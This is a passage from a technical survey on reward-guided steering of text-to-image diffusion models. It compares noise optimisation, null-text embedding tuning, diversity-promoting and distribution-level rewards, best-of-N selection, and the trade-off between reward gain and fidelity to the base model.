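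They also optimised FLUX for the aesthetic score. Without a penalty, held-out HPSv2 and ImageReward scores fell steadily over 500 rounds. With their penalty, the target and held-out scores ended higher than with any earlier regulariser. But they also shuffle the numbers first, so the blind spot remains in principle, and they acknowledge that a low penalty doesn't guarantee typical noise.

Zhai and colleagues argue that no penalty on the noise is enough, because a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different image. That sensitivity doesn't prove drift, since two ordinary seeds also give very different images. A better argument is that typical-looking noise can produce even a one-in-a-billion image. If optimisation led every seed to such images, each noise vector could pass the checks while the outputs as a group drifted far from the base model.

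The MIRA method penalises the output instead. The exact KL divergence is too hard to compute, so MIRA compares the total size of the model's denoising directions in the original and optimised runs. This is a rough substitute, because two quite different images can have the same total. As a separate check, the paper compares the results with 900 base-model images using CMMD, a distance between image sets based on CLIP features. The distance was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for regularised noise optimisation. MIRA also raised the aesthetic score less, so part of the difference comes from milder steering.

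With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the aesthetic score as the target, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images to those from regularised noise optimisation in 80% of comparisons. In a separate study with SDXL and HPSv2 as the target, the figure was only 56%. Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with other steering methods at equal running time, using GPT-4o to choose between the images. For the aesthetic target, MIRA won 53% of comparisons against best-of-50, 58% against Feynman-Kac steering and 38% against DAS, but with only 45 prompts, all three results are within the margin of error. MIRA did better when the target was brightness or darkness, winning between 73% and 82% of comparisons.

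### Optimising the null-text embedding

Classifier-free guidance makes its unprompted prediction using a null-text embedding, the list of numbers that encodes an empty prompt. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales, 2025) adjusts this embedding instead of the noise at every denoising step. The method, Null-TTA, raises the score of the clean-image estimate, with penalties for changing the noise prediction or moving the embedding too far. It then draws three possible next states and keeps the best.

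They argue that changes to text embeddings correspond to changes in meaning, so optimisation should change the picture's content or style without adding meaningless patterns that raise the score. If this were enough to prevent reward hacking, held-out scores should not fall, whatever the target. The table shows results for two targets on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of which is a small JPEG file size.

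| Target | Method | Target result | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Base model | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.23 | 0.34 |
| PickScore | Noise optimisation | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
| PickScore | DAS | 0.258 | 0.289 | 5.38 | 0.87 |
| PickScore | Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.43 | 0.95 |
| JPEG size | Base model | 81.5 kB | 0.279 | 5.24 | 0.34 |
| JPEG size | Noise optimisation | 30.1 kB | 0.236 | 3.99 | −1.54 |
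| JPEG size | Null-TTA | 33.7 kB | 0.253 | 4.65 | −0.89 |

With PickScore as the target, Null-TTA had the highest target score and the highest held-out scores. With file size as the target, all its held-out scores fell well below the base model's, though not as far as noise optimisation's did. PickScore is the easier test because it has a lot in common with the held-out scorers, whereas file size has almost nothing to do with them.

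The embedding penalty also has a large effect. In a test with HPSv2 as the target, making the penalty five times weaker lowered ImageReward from 0.74 to 0.30, slightly below the base model's 0.33. Searching in a semantic space isn't enough to prevent this, because most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any text, so a search can leave the meaningful region there too.

The results suggest that optimising embeddings is safer than optimising noise. In a blind study, 16 participants ranked Null-TTA's image first 42% of the time, compared with 31% for noise optimisation and 27% for DAS. But these tests rate images one at a time, so they don't show whether Null-TTA preserves variety across seeds.

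### Optimising a batch for variety

Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, use noise optimisation to undo diversity collapse. They work with distilled models, which are prone to collapse even without a scorer. For each prompt, they generate four images together and adjust all four noises to maximise

a · (average quality) + b · (variety of the batch) − c · (average norm penalty)

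where a, b and c are weights. In their main tests, HPSv2 measures quality. Variety comes from a determinantal point process (DPP) score, ln det(I + K), where K is the table of similarities between the images' DINOv2 features and I is the identity matrix. For four images, the score is 1.61 if they are identical and 2.77 if they are unrelated.

The DPP score depends on the whole set, not just the average distance. A set of three identical images and a fourth unrelated to them has an average distance of 0.5, and so does a set of four images in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The DPP score is 2.08 for the first set and 2.47 for the second. A set with a single odd image scores lower than an evenly varied one, but higher than four identical images.

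Optimisation stops when variety reaches a chosen target or the compute budget runs out. For FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, the method also checks image quality. If an image's HPSv2 score falls below a threshold, the method restores the last version of its noise that passed.

The table shows results on GenEval prompts. DreamSim is the average pairwise distance between images, measured by a network trained to match human judgements of similarity. "Select from 64" is an earlier method that generates 64 candidates and picks four varied ones.

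| Model | Method | DreamSim | Vendi score (maximum 4) | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | Independent seeds | 0.262 | 2.00 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Select from 64 | 0.336 | 2.77 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Noise optimisation | 0.457 | 4.00 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Independent seeds | 0.307 | 2.01 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Select from 64 | 0.413 | 2.47 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Noise optimisation | 0.446 | 2.75 | 0.293 |

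The Vendi score uses the same features as the DPP score, so SDXL-Turbo's perfect Vendi score is not independent evidence. The rise in DreamSim is more informative. In a version of the test that used pairwise DINOv2 distances, participants judged the optimised SDXL-Turbo set more varied than independent samples for 89% of prompts. After nine rounds of optimisation, or about three seconds, this version overtook selection from 64 candidates. Outputs from two other fast models, PixArt-α and SANA-Sprint, also became more varied.

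On FLUX.1-schnell, the average HPSv2 score ended at 0.293, below the threshold of 0.31. Independent samples averaged only 0.304, so many images probably started below the threshold and had no passing version to go back to.

The optimised noise kept a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but its low frequencies changed the most. Neither a norm penalty nor a penalty averaged over shuffles would detect this change. Harrington and colleagues therefore tried starting from "pink" noise, which has slightly stronger low frequencies. Without optimisation, this increased the variety of FLUX.1-schnell's images (Vendi score rose from 2.01 to 2.21) with a small loss of quality (HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.297). Stronger versions caused patchy artifacts.

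### Repulsion between samples

Images can also repel one another during denoising. *Particle Guidance* (Corso, Xu and colleagues, 2023) denoises several samples together and adds the gradient of a function of the whole set. If the function is higher when the samples are further apart, its gradient pushes similar samples apart. The function can be fixed or learned by a network.

Repulsion changes how often each kind of image appears, even if it doesn't change what any single image looks like. In the four-composition example, the base shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the sampler draws two images and rejects every matching pair, the share of the most common composition falls to 34% and that of the rarest rises to 13%. With four images and no repeats, every composition gets exactly 25%, and the distribution of a single image has a KL divergence of 0.12 nats from the base. The set is more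 varied, but it no longer reflects the model's proportions. Harrington and colleagues' method has the same effect if it reaches its maximum variety.

Repulsion can also be too weak to have much effect. When Harrington and colleagues tested particle guidance on FLUX.1-schnell, the Vendi score rose only from 2.01 to 2.05, and DreamSim fell slightly. This model uses very few denoising steps, so repulsion has little opportunity to act.

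### Scoring a whole distribution

A set-level score can give the hundredth image of a golden retriever less credit than the first. It can also reward the set for matching a reference population, which controls how often each kind of image appears as well as how much the images vary.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, do this in training, with FID as the score. Generating enough images to recalculate FID from scratch for every update would take too much computation, so they use a shortcut:

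1. Generate 5,000 images with the current model.
2. Replace 50 of them with new images of the same classes.
3. Calculate the FID of the changed set against real images, and give all 50 new images its negative as their reward.
4. Repeat with other groups of 50, and train on the groups with the best rewards.

The 50 images share one reward, so a poor image can benefit from being in a good group. Averaging over many groups reduces this problem. The method generates a fresh set of 5,000 every ten training steps to keep up with the changing model.

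On ImageNet, this lowered SiT-XL/2's FID from 8.30 to 5.77. Training the same model on ImageReward raised FID to 34.26 and produced much less varied images with strange rainbow patterns. The first method targeted FID, so its advantage there isn't surprising. But the Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features, which training didn't use, fell by 28%, almost as much as FID's 30%, which suggests that the improvement wasn't specific to Inception features. Both distances still compare only means and covariances, and both fall as images move towards real photographs, which is deliberate drift from the base model.

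*TMPO* (2026), another training method, keeps the scorer but changes the goal. It trains the model to produce images in proportion to their rewards instead of maximising the average reward. In a small test with several high-reward clusters, ordinary reward maximisation collapsed to one cluster even with a KL penalty, while TMPO covered them all.

### How optimisation can game a set-level score

Unwanted differences between images can raise a variety score. Harrington and colleagues found that optimising DreamSim sometimes blurred one image, which made it different from the rest. Optimising a score based on colour histograms led to plain backgrounds in different colours. Changing the content can also raise the score, since a dog, a cat and an empty room are more varied than three dogs.

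A second variety measure may not reveal a loss of image quality or prompt match. Optimising DreamSim raised it from 0.249 to 0.763, and every other reported variety measure rose too, but HPSv2 fell from 0.263 to 0.243 and PickScore from 0.224 to 0.216. Optimising the DPP score did less harm, lowering HPSv2 only to 0.261 and PickScore to 0.219. An evaluation of variety therefore also needs a separate check of each image's quality and its match with the prompt.

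*GARDO* (2025), a training method, adds a diversity bonus to the reward only for images that already score above average. If the scorer penalises blur, a blurred image can't earn the bonus just by being unusual. But if the scorer gives glossy images higher scores, the bonus will encourage different glossy images, and the set can score well on both quality and variety even though every image shares the same bias.

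## Weighing reward gain against fidelity to the base model

With every steering method, raising the average score causes some drift from the base model. The reward-tilted distribution reaches any given average score with the least KL divergence from the base model. Its formula also shows how quickly the divergence needed for each further gain increases.

### The price of a higher score

Let m be the average score under the tilt p_λ, and Var(r) the variance of the scores under the same distribution. Both m and the KL divergence change with λ:

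1. The derivative of ln Z with respect to λ is m, because differentiating exp(λr) brings down a factor of r.
2. Differentiating again gives the variance, so m grows at the rate Var(r) as λ rises.
3. The KL divergence is λm − ln Z. Its derivative is m + λ · Var(r) − m, which simplifies to λ · Var(r).

The KL divergence therefore grows λ times as fast as the average score, so a small gain at a given λ adds λ nats of divergence per point. The first gains add almost no divergence, and each later gain of the same size adds more.

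In the four-composition example, raising λ from 0 to 1 lifts the average score from 1.00 to 2.08 and increases divergence from the base model by 0.54 nats, or about 0.5 nats per point. Raising λ from 1 to 3 lifts the average score only to 2.90 and adds another 1.35 nats, or about 1.7 per point. Each ratio lies between the starting and ending values of λ for that step, as the formula requires.

Drift measured in nats is easier to picture as a fraction of images kept. Keeping a fraction f of the base model's images and discarding the rest gives a KL divergence of ln(1/f), so a drift of 0.54 nats is as large as the drift from keeping 58% of the images, and 1.89 nats corresponds to keeping 15%.

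If the base model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the variance stays the same at every λ. The gain is then λσ² and the KL divergence λ²σ²/2, so

gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

Doubling the reward gain requires four times the drift from the base model. Mroueh proves that no method can do better than this when the distribution of reward scores has tails no heavier than a bell curve's. A better algorithm can help a sampler reach this limit but not exceed it.

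### How close best-of-N comes

If scores are normally distributed, the average score of the best of N candidates is known. We can therefore compare the drift from best-of-N sampling, measured in nats, with the minimum drift needed to reach that average.

| N | Gain in standard deviations | Least possible drift | Drift of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.56 | 1.84 |
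| 64 | 2.34 | 2.75 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 3.99 | 4.55 |

Best-of-N wastes between 0.1 and 0.6 nats here because it ignores the size of score differences. The waste nearly disappears if the goal is a high rank instead of a high score. The density of the selected image is N · F(r(x))^(N−1) · p(x), which equals N · p(x) · exp((N − 1) · ln F(r(x))). Best-of-N is therefore an exact tilt of p by ln F(r), the logarithm of the image's rank, with λ = N − 1. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the same two density formulas to find when best-of-N and a tilt coincide.

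In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) replace each score with its percentile, which makes the scores uniform between 0 and 1. On that scale, best-of-4 reaches an average score of 0.80 with 0.636 nats of drift, and the minimum drift for that average is 0.617 nats. Their variant, Best-of-Poisson, sets the number of candidates to one plus a Poisson-distributed random number. Its drift stays within 0.007 nats of the minimum at every strength, and its average number of candidates can be any value from one upwards.

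Other theory reaches a similar conclusion under stronger assumptions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-N approaches the tilt for long sequences whose parts are independent and contribute separately to the score. Images don't fit these assumptions well. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that the known results also need bounded scores. Mroueh's bound on the distance between best-of-N and the tilt at finite N is very loose. For scores between −2 and 2, it exceeds 50 nats at N = 96, although best-of-96 drifts only 3.57 nats from the base model.

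In the bell-curve case, the λ that matches a given N is the gain in the table divided by σ, so best-of-64 corresponds to λ = 2.34/σ. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate formula for language models, in which the matching λ also shrinks as the scores spread out and grows very slowly with N.

Yang and colleagues also prove that if a method stays within the same KL budget as the tilt and its average score is at most ε lower, its KL divergence from the tilt is at most λε. At λ = 2, for example, a method that scores 0.05 points lower is within 0.1 nats of the tilt. Two methods that both come this close to the tilt's score within that budget must produce nearly the same distribution, and so nearly the same variety. If one method keeps much more variety than another at the same average score, either it drifts further from the base model or the other method scores well below the highest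 average its KL budget allows.

### Measuring fidelity when KL is out of reach

Very few steering methods other than best-of-N have a formula for their drift. Calculating KL(q‖p) requires the probability of a finished image under both samplers. A diffusion model can reach the same image along countless denoising paths, and summing their probabilities is impractical.

Jena and colleagues use the usual substitute, which is the sum of the KL divergences of the individual denoising steps. For samplers that add the same amount of noise, each divergence depends on the squared difference between the two noise predictions. The sum is an upper bound because it also includes differences between paths that end in the same image. The bound can be far too high, and for a deterministic sampler it is infinite whenever the two predictions differ.

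Most studies therefore replace KL with other measures, such as FID and recall against base-model images, average pairwise distance, or held-out scorers. These substitutes can rank methods differently by faithfulness, and so can exact distances. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) compares KL with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples have to move to turn one distribution into another.

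In their example, the base distribution consists of two equal bell curves centred at −2 and 2, and the score peaks at 2. With a KL penalty, the best distribution mostly changes the proportions of the two curves, with about 89% of samples coming from the upper one. With a Wasserstein penalty of similar strength, every sample moves halfway towards 2. The proportions stay at 50:50, but the centre of the lower curve moves to 0, where the base density is about 3% of its peak.

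The Wasserstein solution preserves the mix of kinds but produces samples that the base model rarely makes. Likewise, adding a faint pattern to every image changes the pixels very little, so the result counts as faithful under a pixel-based distance even if the base model never produces the pattern. A claim that a method "stays close to the base model" therefore means little without a stated distance.

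### Blending two models during sampling

Jena and colleagues plot reward against fidelity for several ways of restraining a fine-tuned model. Their own method, annealed importance guidance (AIG), runs the base model and the tuned model side by side and blends their predictions at each denoising step:

ε̂ = γ · ε̂_base + (1 − γ) · ε̂_tuned

The weight γ starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the end of sampling, so the base model controls the early steps, which settle the composition, and the tuned model controls the later ones, which add detail and style. Users can change the schedule for γ without retraining.

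AIG was compared with two alternatives on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each tuned on either PickScore or HPSv2. One alternative adds a KL penalty during training, which takes a separate run of 32 GPU hours for each penalty strength. The other shrinks the change in the model's weights by a constant factor. To measure fidelity, 50 images were generated for each of 40 prompts and compared with base-model images from the same seeds.

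For the models tuned on PickScore, AIG gave the best trade-off as measured by FID, recall and a distance that compares only the spread of the images. For those tuned on HPSv2, its lead was smaller, and the KL penalty overtook weight shrinking. Weight shrinking did nearly as well as AIG on FID but had lower recall, especially with SDXL. With only 2,000 images per model and 2,048 Inception features, small differences in FID are not very reliable.

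In the user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes, comparing sets of nine images. They preferred AIG to the unrestrained tuned model for both diversity and quality, and AIG's images matched the prompt about as well. These results held when each person's votes counted equally. The study shows that some restraint helps, but it didn't include the KL penalty, weight shrinking or the base model, so it doesn't show that AIG is the best kind.

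AIG needs a tuned model, but its schedule is also relevant to ordinary steering. Like AIG, tempering in DAS and reward damping apply the score more strongly in the later steps. Applying it late can do little to fix a wrong composition. AIG relies on the assumption that each kind of image from the base model has a high-scoring version nearby. Jena and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for style but not for the number or position of objects, and AIG did not improve prompt matching much.

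### Search and fine-tuning on the same task

DAV, Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning method, allows a more direct comparison because it uses steering to produce its training data. It alternates between searching with the current model, using gradients of the score and resampling among several candidate next states, and training the model to reproduce the denoising paths it found. This training penalises the model for missing any kind of image in the search results, whereas ordinary reward maximisation allows it to converge on one kind. A version called DAV-KL also penalises departures from the base model's predictions.

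The search can also run on the tuned model when a user generates images, and the last two rows below show the results. The aesthetic-score test is the same one used earlier to compare DRaFT, DAV and DAS. DDPO and TDPO fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning.

| Method | Aesthetic score (optimised) | LPIPS-A (variety) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
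| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV plus search | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| DAV-KL plus search | 8.66 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

Adding search to DAV-KL raised the aesthetic score by 1.67 points and left the other two columns almost unchanged. The same pattern holds for DAV. In this test, the measured loss of variety came with the fine-tuning, and search caused almost no further loss. However, LPIPS-A is a weak measure of variety among images for the same prompt.

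DAS beats DAV-KL on both aesthetics and variety but scores slightly lower on ImageReward. Adding search to DAV-KL puts it 1.4 aesthetic points above DAS, but with an LPIPS-A of 0.58 rather than 0.65. The two methods' ImageReward scores, 1.07 and 1.14, are within the margin of error, so they give little reason to accept the loss of variety. The highest aesthetic score, 9.18, came with an ImageReward score no better than the base model's. The last few points of that aesthetic score may reflect the predictor's biases more than any improvement a person would notice.

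Methods are easiest to compare when either reward or diversity is held fixed. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues report that their fine-tuning method kept 4% to 81% more diversity than its rivals at the same reward, and reached 14% to 56% more reward at the same diversity. These ranges are wide because the trade-off depends heavily on the scorer and the rival method.

### Why no fast method can always reach the tilt

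A sampler that produced the exact tilt would always achieve the best trade-off between reward and fidelity to the base model, but for some reward functions it almost certainly can't be fast. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) assume a perfect diffusion model and ask when an algorithm can sample from the tilt in time that grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

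The easiest case is a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the image's values. The blueness score described earlier is an example. If v holds the weights multiplied by λ, and σ² is the share of noise in the state x, the tilted sampler should follow

∇ ln p_σ(x + σ²v / √(1 − σ²)) + v / √(1 − σ²)

The first term is the base model's usual output, evaluated at a shifted state, and the second is a constant push. The sampler doesn't need to estimate the finished image, so it avoids the errors of ordinary gradient guidance. However, with a model such as FLUX.1, blueness is linear in the pixels but not in the compressed image the sampler works on.

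The hard case looks almost as simple. The score depends on one weighted sum, and falls with the squared distance between that sum and a target. The proof uses a puzzle called Partition, which asks whether a list of d whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals:

1. Let the base model produce d values, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The ideal denoiser for this model is easy to compute.
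2. Attach these signs to the numbers in the list and call their sum S. An equal split gives S = 0.
3. Set the score to −(d + 5) · S², with λ = 1. An equal split has weight 1 in the tilt, and any other has weight e^(−(d+5)) or less.
4. There are at most 2^d unequal splits, so their total weight is below 0.005. If an equal split exists, the tilted sampler returns one at least 99.5% of the time.

For the list 3, 1, 1, 1, two of the 16 sign patterns give S = 0, and the tilted distribution puts practically all its probability on them. Partition is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast way to solve it for long lists of very large numbers. A fast sampler that worked for every such tilt, even approximately, would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

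The result is a worst case, and a natural image distribution needn't contain a problem as hard as Partition. In the earlier bell-curve example, the score also fell with squared distance from a target, but the exact tilt had a simple formula. The proof relies on numbers that grow exponentially, and Partition is easy when the numbers are small. Moitra and colleagues believe an algorithm whose running time grows moderately with the size of the numbers is also unlikely, but they haven't ruled it out. They also assume exact denoising, and the effect of a real model's errors is an open question.

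Some curved scores are tractable. If the score rises with the square of one or a few weighted sums, the tilt is a mixture of linear tilts, so a sampler can pick one of them at random and apply the method above. In their second paper, Moitra and colleagues extend this to any convex (upward-curving) score that depends on only k weighted sums. This can take up to (1 + 4LR)^k linear tilts, where L is the steepness of the score and R the range of the sums. With LR = 10, that is 1,681 for k = 2 and about 10¹⁶ for k = 10. Neural scorers depend on hundreds of features and curve both upwards and downwards, so these guarantees don't cover them.

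The same paper finds that switching to Wasserstein distance makes the hard case easy. The sampler draws an image from the base model and moves it to the nearby point with the best balance of reward and distance. However, this solves a different problem, and it can produce images that the base model would rarely generate.

These results mean that particle steering's convergence with unlimited particles is weak evidence of how it behaves with four or sixteen. For some combinations of model and scorer, the number of particles needed must grow faster than any polynomial, unless the widely held assumption about NP is wrong.

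Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution takes few draws when high-scoring images are common. If the maximum score is known, a sampler can draw images from the base model and accept each with probability exp(λ · (score − maximum)). The accepted images follow the tilt exactly. In the four-composition example, this takes on average about 4 draws per accepted image at λ = 1 and 9 at λ = 3. The average can never exceed 10, because the best composition, which is always accepted, makes up a tenth of the base output. For a target that appears once in a billion images, the same procedure could need a billion draws.

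### What fidelity is worth

Beirami and colleagues give the standard argument that a small KL divergence is desirable because it largely preserves what the base model can do. A scorer returns one number, which doesn't measure most of what makes an image plausible or distinct from other images. The base model learned those things from its training images. Staying close to it protects qualities that nobody thought to score, such as ordinary lighting or a recognizable fly.

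The strongest objection to KL divergence as a measure of fidelity is that it penalises every change to the base model's distribution, good or bad. Removing malformed hands that appear in 40% of images adds as much KL as removing a harmless composition that appears in 40%. A practitioner who cares about realism and variety could instead measure both and add them to the reward. This works for known qualities, but optimisation tends to exploit whatever the reward leaves out. A KL limit gives some protection against flaws that nobody has identified yet.

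Coverage is a stronger argument for people who need many images. Liu and colleagues point out that some applications depend on having diverse candidates, and a synthetic dataset is the clearest case. In the four-composition example, the two lowest-scoring compositions make up 70% of the base model's images but only 0.3% after best-of-16 selection, so a dataset of 1,000 images would contain about three of them. A classifier trained on that dataset would get almost no examples of compositions that were originally the majority. The dataset's builder can use prompts to specify the variation they can list in advance, but much of a generator's value lies in variation that nobody listed.

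One argument against fidelity is that it preserves the base model's mistakes. On prompts that specify relative positions, SDXL placed objects correctly in only 6% of single images. Jena and colleagues describe a related problem, reference mismatch. If people prefer a style that the base model rarely produces, a penalty for leaving the base model keeps the tuned model from adopting that style. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that a KL constraint limits how well a tuned model can learn new content.

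A defender of fidelity can accept all of this and still object to steering with a general preference scorer. Such a scorer doesn't target the known fault and may add other biases, as when optimising for HPS or ImageReward turned varied subjects White. A pass-or-fail check for the fault is safer, because an exact tilt then only moves probability from failing samples to passing ones. The base model's faults are therefore a reason to accept large drift that corrects them, but not drift in other directions.

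The other argument against fidelity is that some users want only one good picture. They never see the 99 similar pictures that other seeds would have given, so the loss of variety does them no harm, and neither does a large KL divergence if the picture is good.

This argument has two limits. First, drift towards a scorer's errors damages even a single picture, so this user still needs protection from reward hacking. Second, if thousands of people use the same scorer, their pictures can grow alike even though each person is satisfied, as in the earlier example of the glossy look. The company that sets the default has more reason to care about this similarity than the individual user, who has little.

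### Choosing λ, N and when to stop

Since the next point of reward adds λ nats of divergence from the base model, λ should equal the number of nats a user is willing to accept for that point. This number depends on what the images are for.

When the user wants only one picture, the main risk is reward hacking, so the user should stop optimizing the reward when real quality stops improving. Khalaf and colleagues call this point the hacking threshold. Suppose an image's quality equals its score percentile, except that the top 2% of scores belong to worthless images that the scorer overrates. The average quality of the highest-scoring of N images is then N/(N + 1) · 0.98^(N+1). It rises from 0.48 at N = 1 to 0.74 at N = 7, then falls to 0.67 at N = 16 and 0.26 at N = 64, which is worse than no selection. If the share of overrated images is a small number f, the best N is roughly 1/√f.

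Nobody knows f in advance, so the user has to estimate the threshold. Khalaf and colleagues do this for language models using outputs that have both a scorer's rating and a trusted one. For images, the trusted rating could come from humans or from a held-out scorer unrelated to the first. In Ma and colleagues' DrawBench test, Gemini's grade stayed above the unselected baseline whichever scorer chose the best of 96 images, which suggests that few of the top-scoring FLUX.1 images were worthless.

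Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that average quality has at most one turning point as N grows, which would make the threshold easy to find. As stated, the theorem is too broad because it covers any bounded measure of quality. Suppose quality is 1 between the 40th and 70th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average is then 0.35 at N = 2, 0.12 at N = 10, 0.94 at N = 500 and almost 0 at N = 50,000. A search that stops at the first fall would miss the higher peak, so a few widely spaced values of N are worth testing.

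A user choosing from a few pictures needs them to differ in ways the user cares about. If the user's taste is unrelated to the score, picking the favorite of four improves how much they like the result by 1.03 standard deviations on average. In Singhal and colleagues' SDXL test, steering four particles at λ = 10 cut the typical distance between images by almost half and raised the best ImageReward score only slightly. If the spread in how much the user likes the pictures shrinks equally, the gain falls to about 0.55 of the original standard deviations. This user is better off with a small λ, or with four separate best-of-N searches that start from different noise.

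When the samples will form a dataset, the limit on λ should depend on which images the dataset must keep. A score gap of d points between two kinds of image changes their ratio by a factor of exp(λd), so keeping that factor at or below c requires λ ≤ ln(c)/d. With a half-point gap and a maximum factor of 2, λ can be at most about 1.4, far below the 10 that Singhal and colleagues used.

Best-of-N reaches such limits very early. The table shows how common an image becomes, relative to the base model, depending on its score percentile.

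| N | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 2.92 |
| 8 | under 0.01 | 0.06 | 3.83 |
| 16 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 3.29 |

Even best-of-4 removes most low-scoring images. If the goal is to remove bad images, discarding the lowest-scoring 10% gives a divergence from the base model of only 0.11 nats and keeps the rest in their original proportions. The builder should check which images fall in that 10%, since a scorer that gives low scores to bleak or abstract pictures will put them there.

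When the model usually gets a prompt wrong, the sampler should generate images until one passes a check and then stop. This gives an exact sample from the model's successes, whereas continuing to search for the prettiest success adds unnecessary drift. However, the check can be wrong. If 5% of generated images are correct, and the check accepts all of them along with 1% of the incorrect ones, about 16% of the images it passes will be incorrect.

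Gradient guidance and noise optimisation need more caution because their drift, unlike that of best-of-N, has no built-in limit. A strength that suits one model may also fail on another. When Jena and colleagues tuned models on PickScore with a KL penalty, SDXL worked well with a penalty weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. A target score, as in TRAILMIX, transfers between prompts more easily than a fixed λ or number of rounds, but choosing the target still requires looking at images or using a scorer that was not used for steering.
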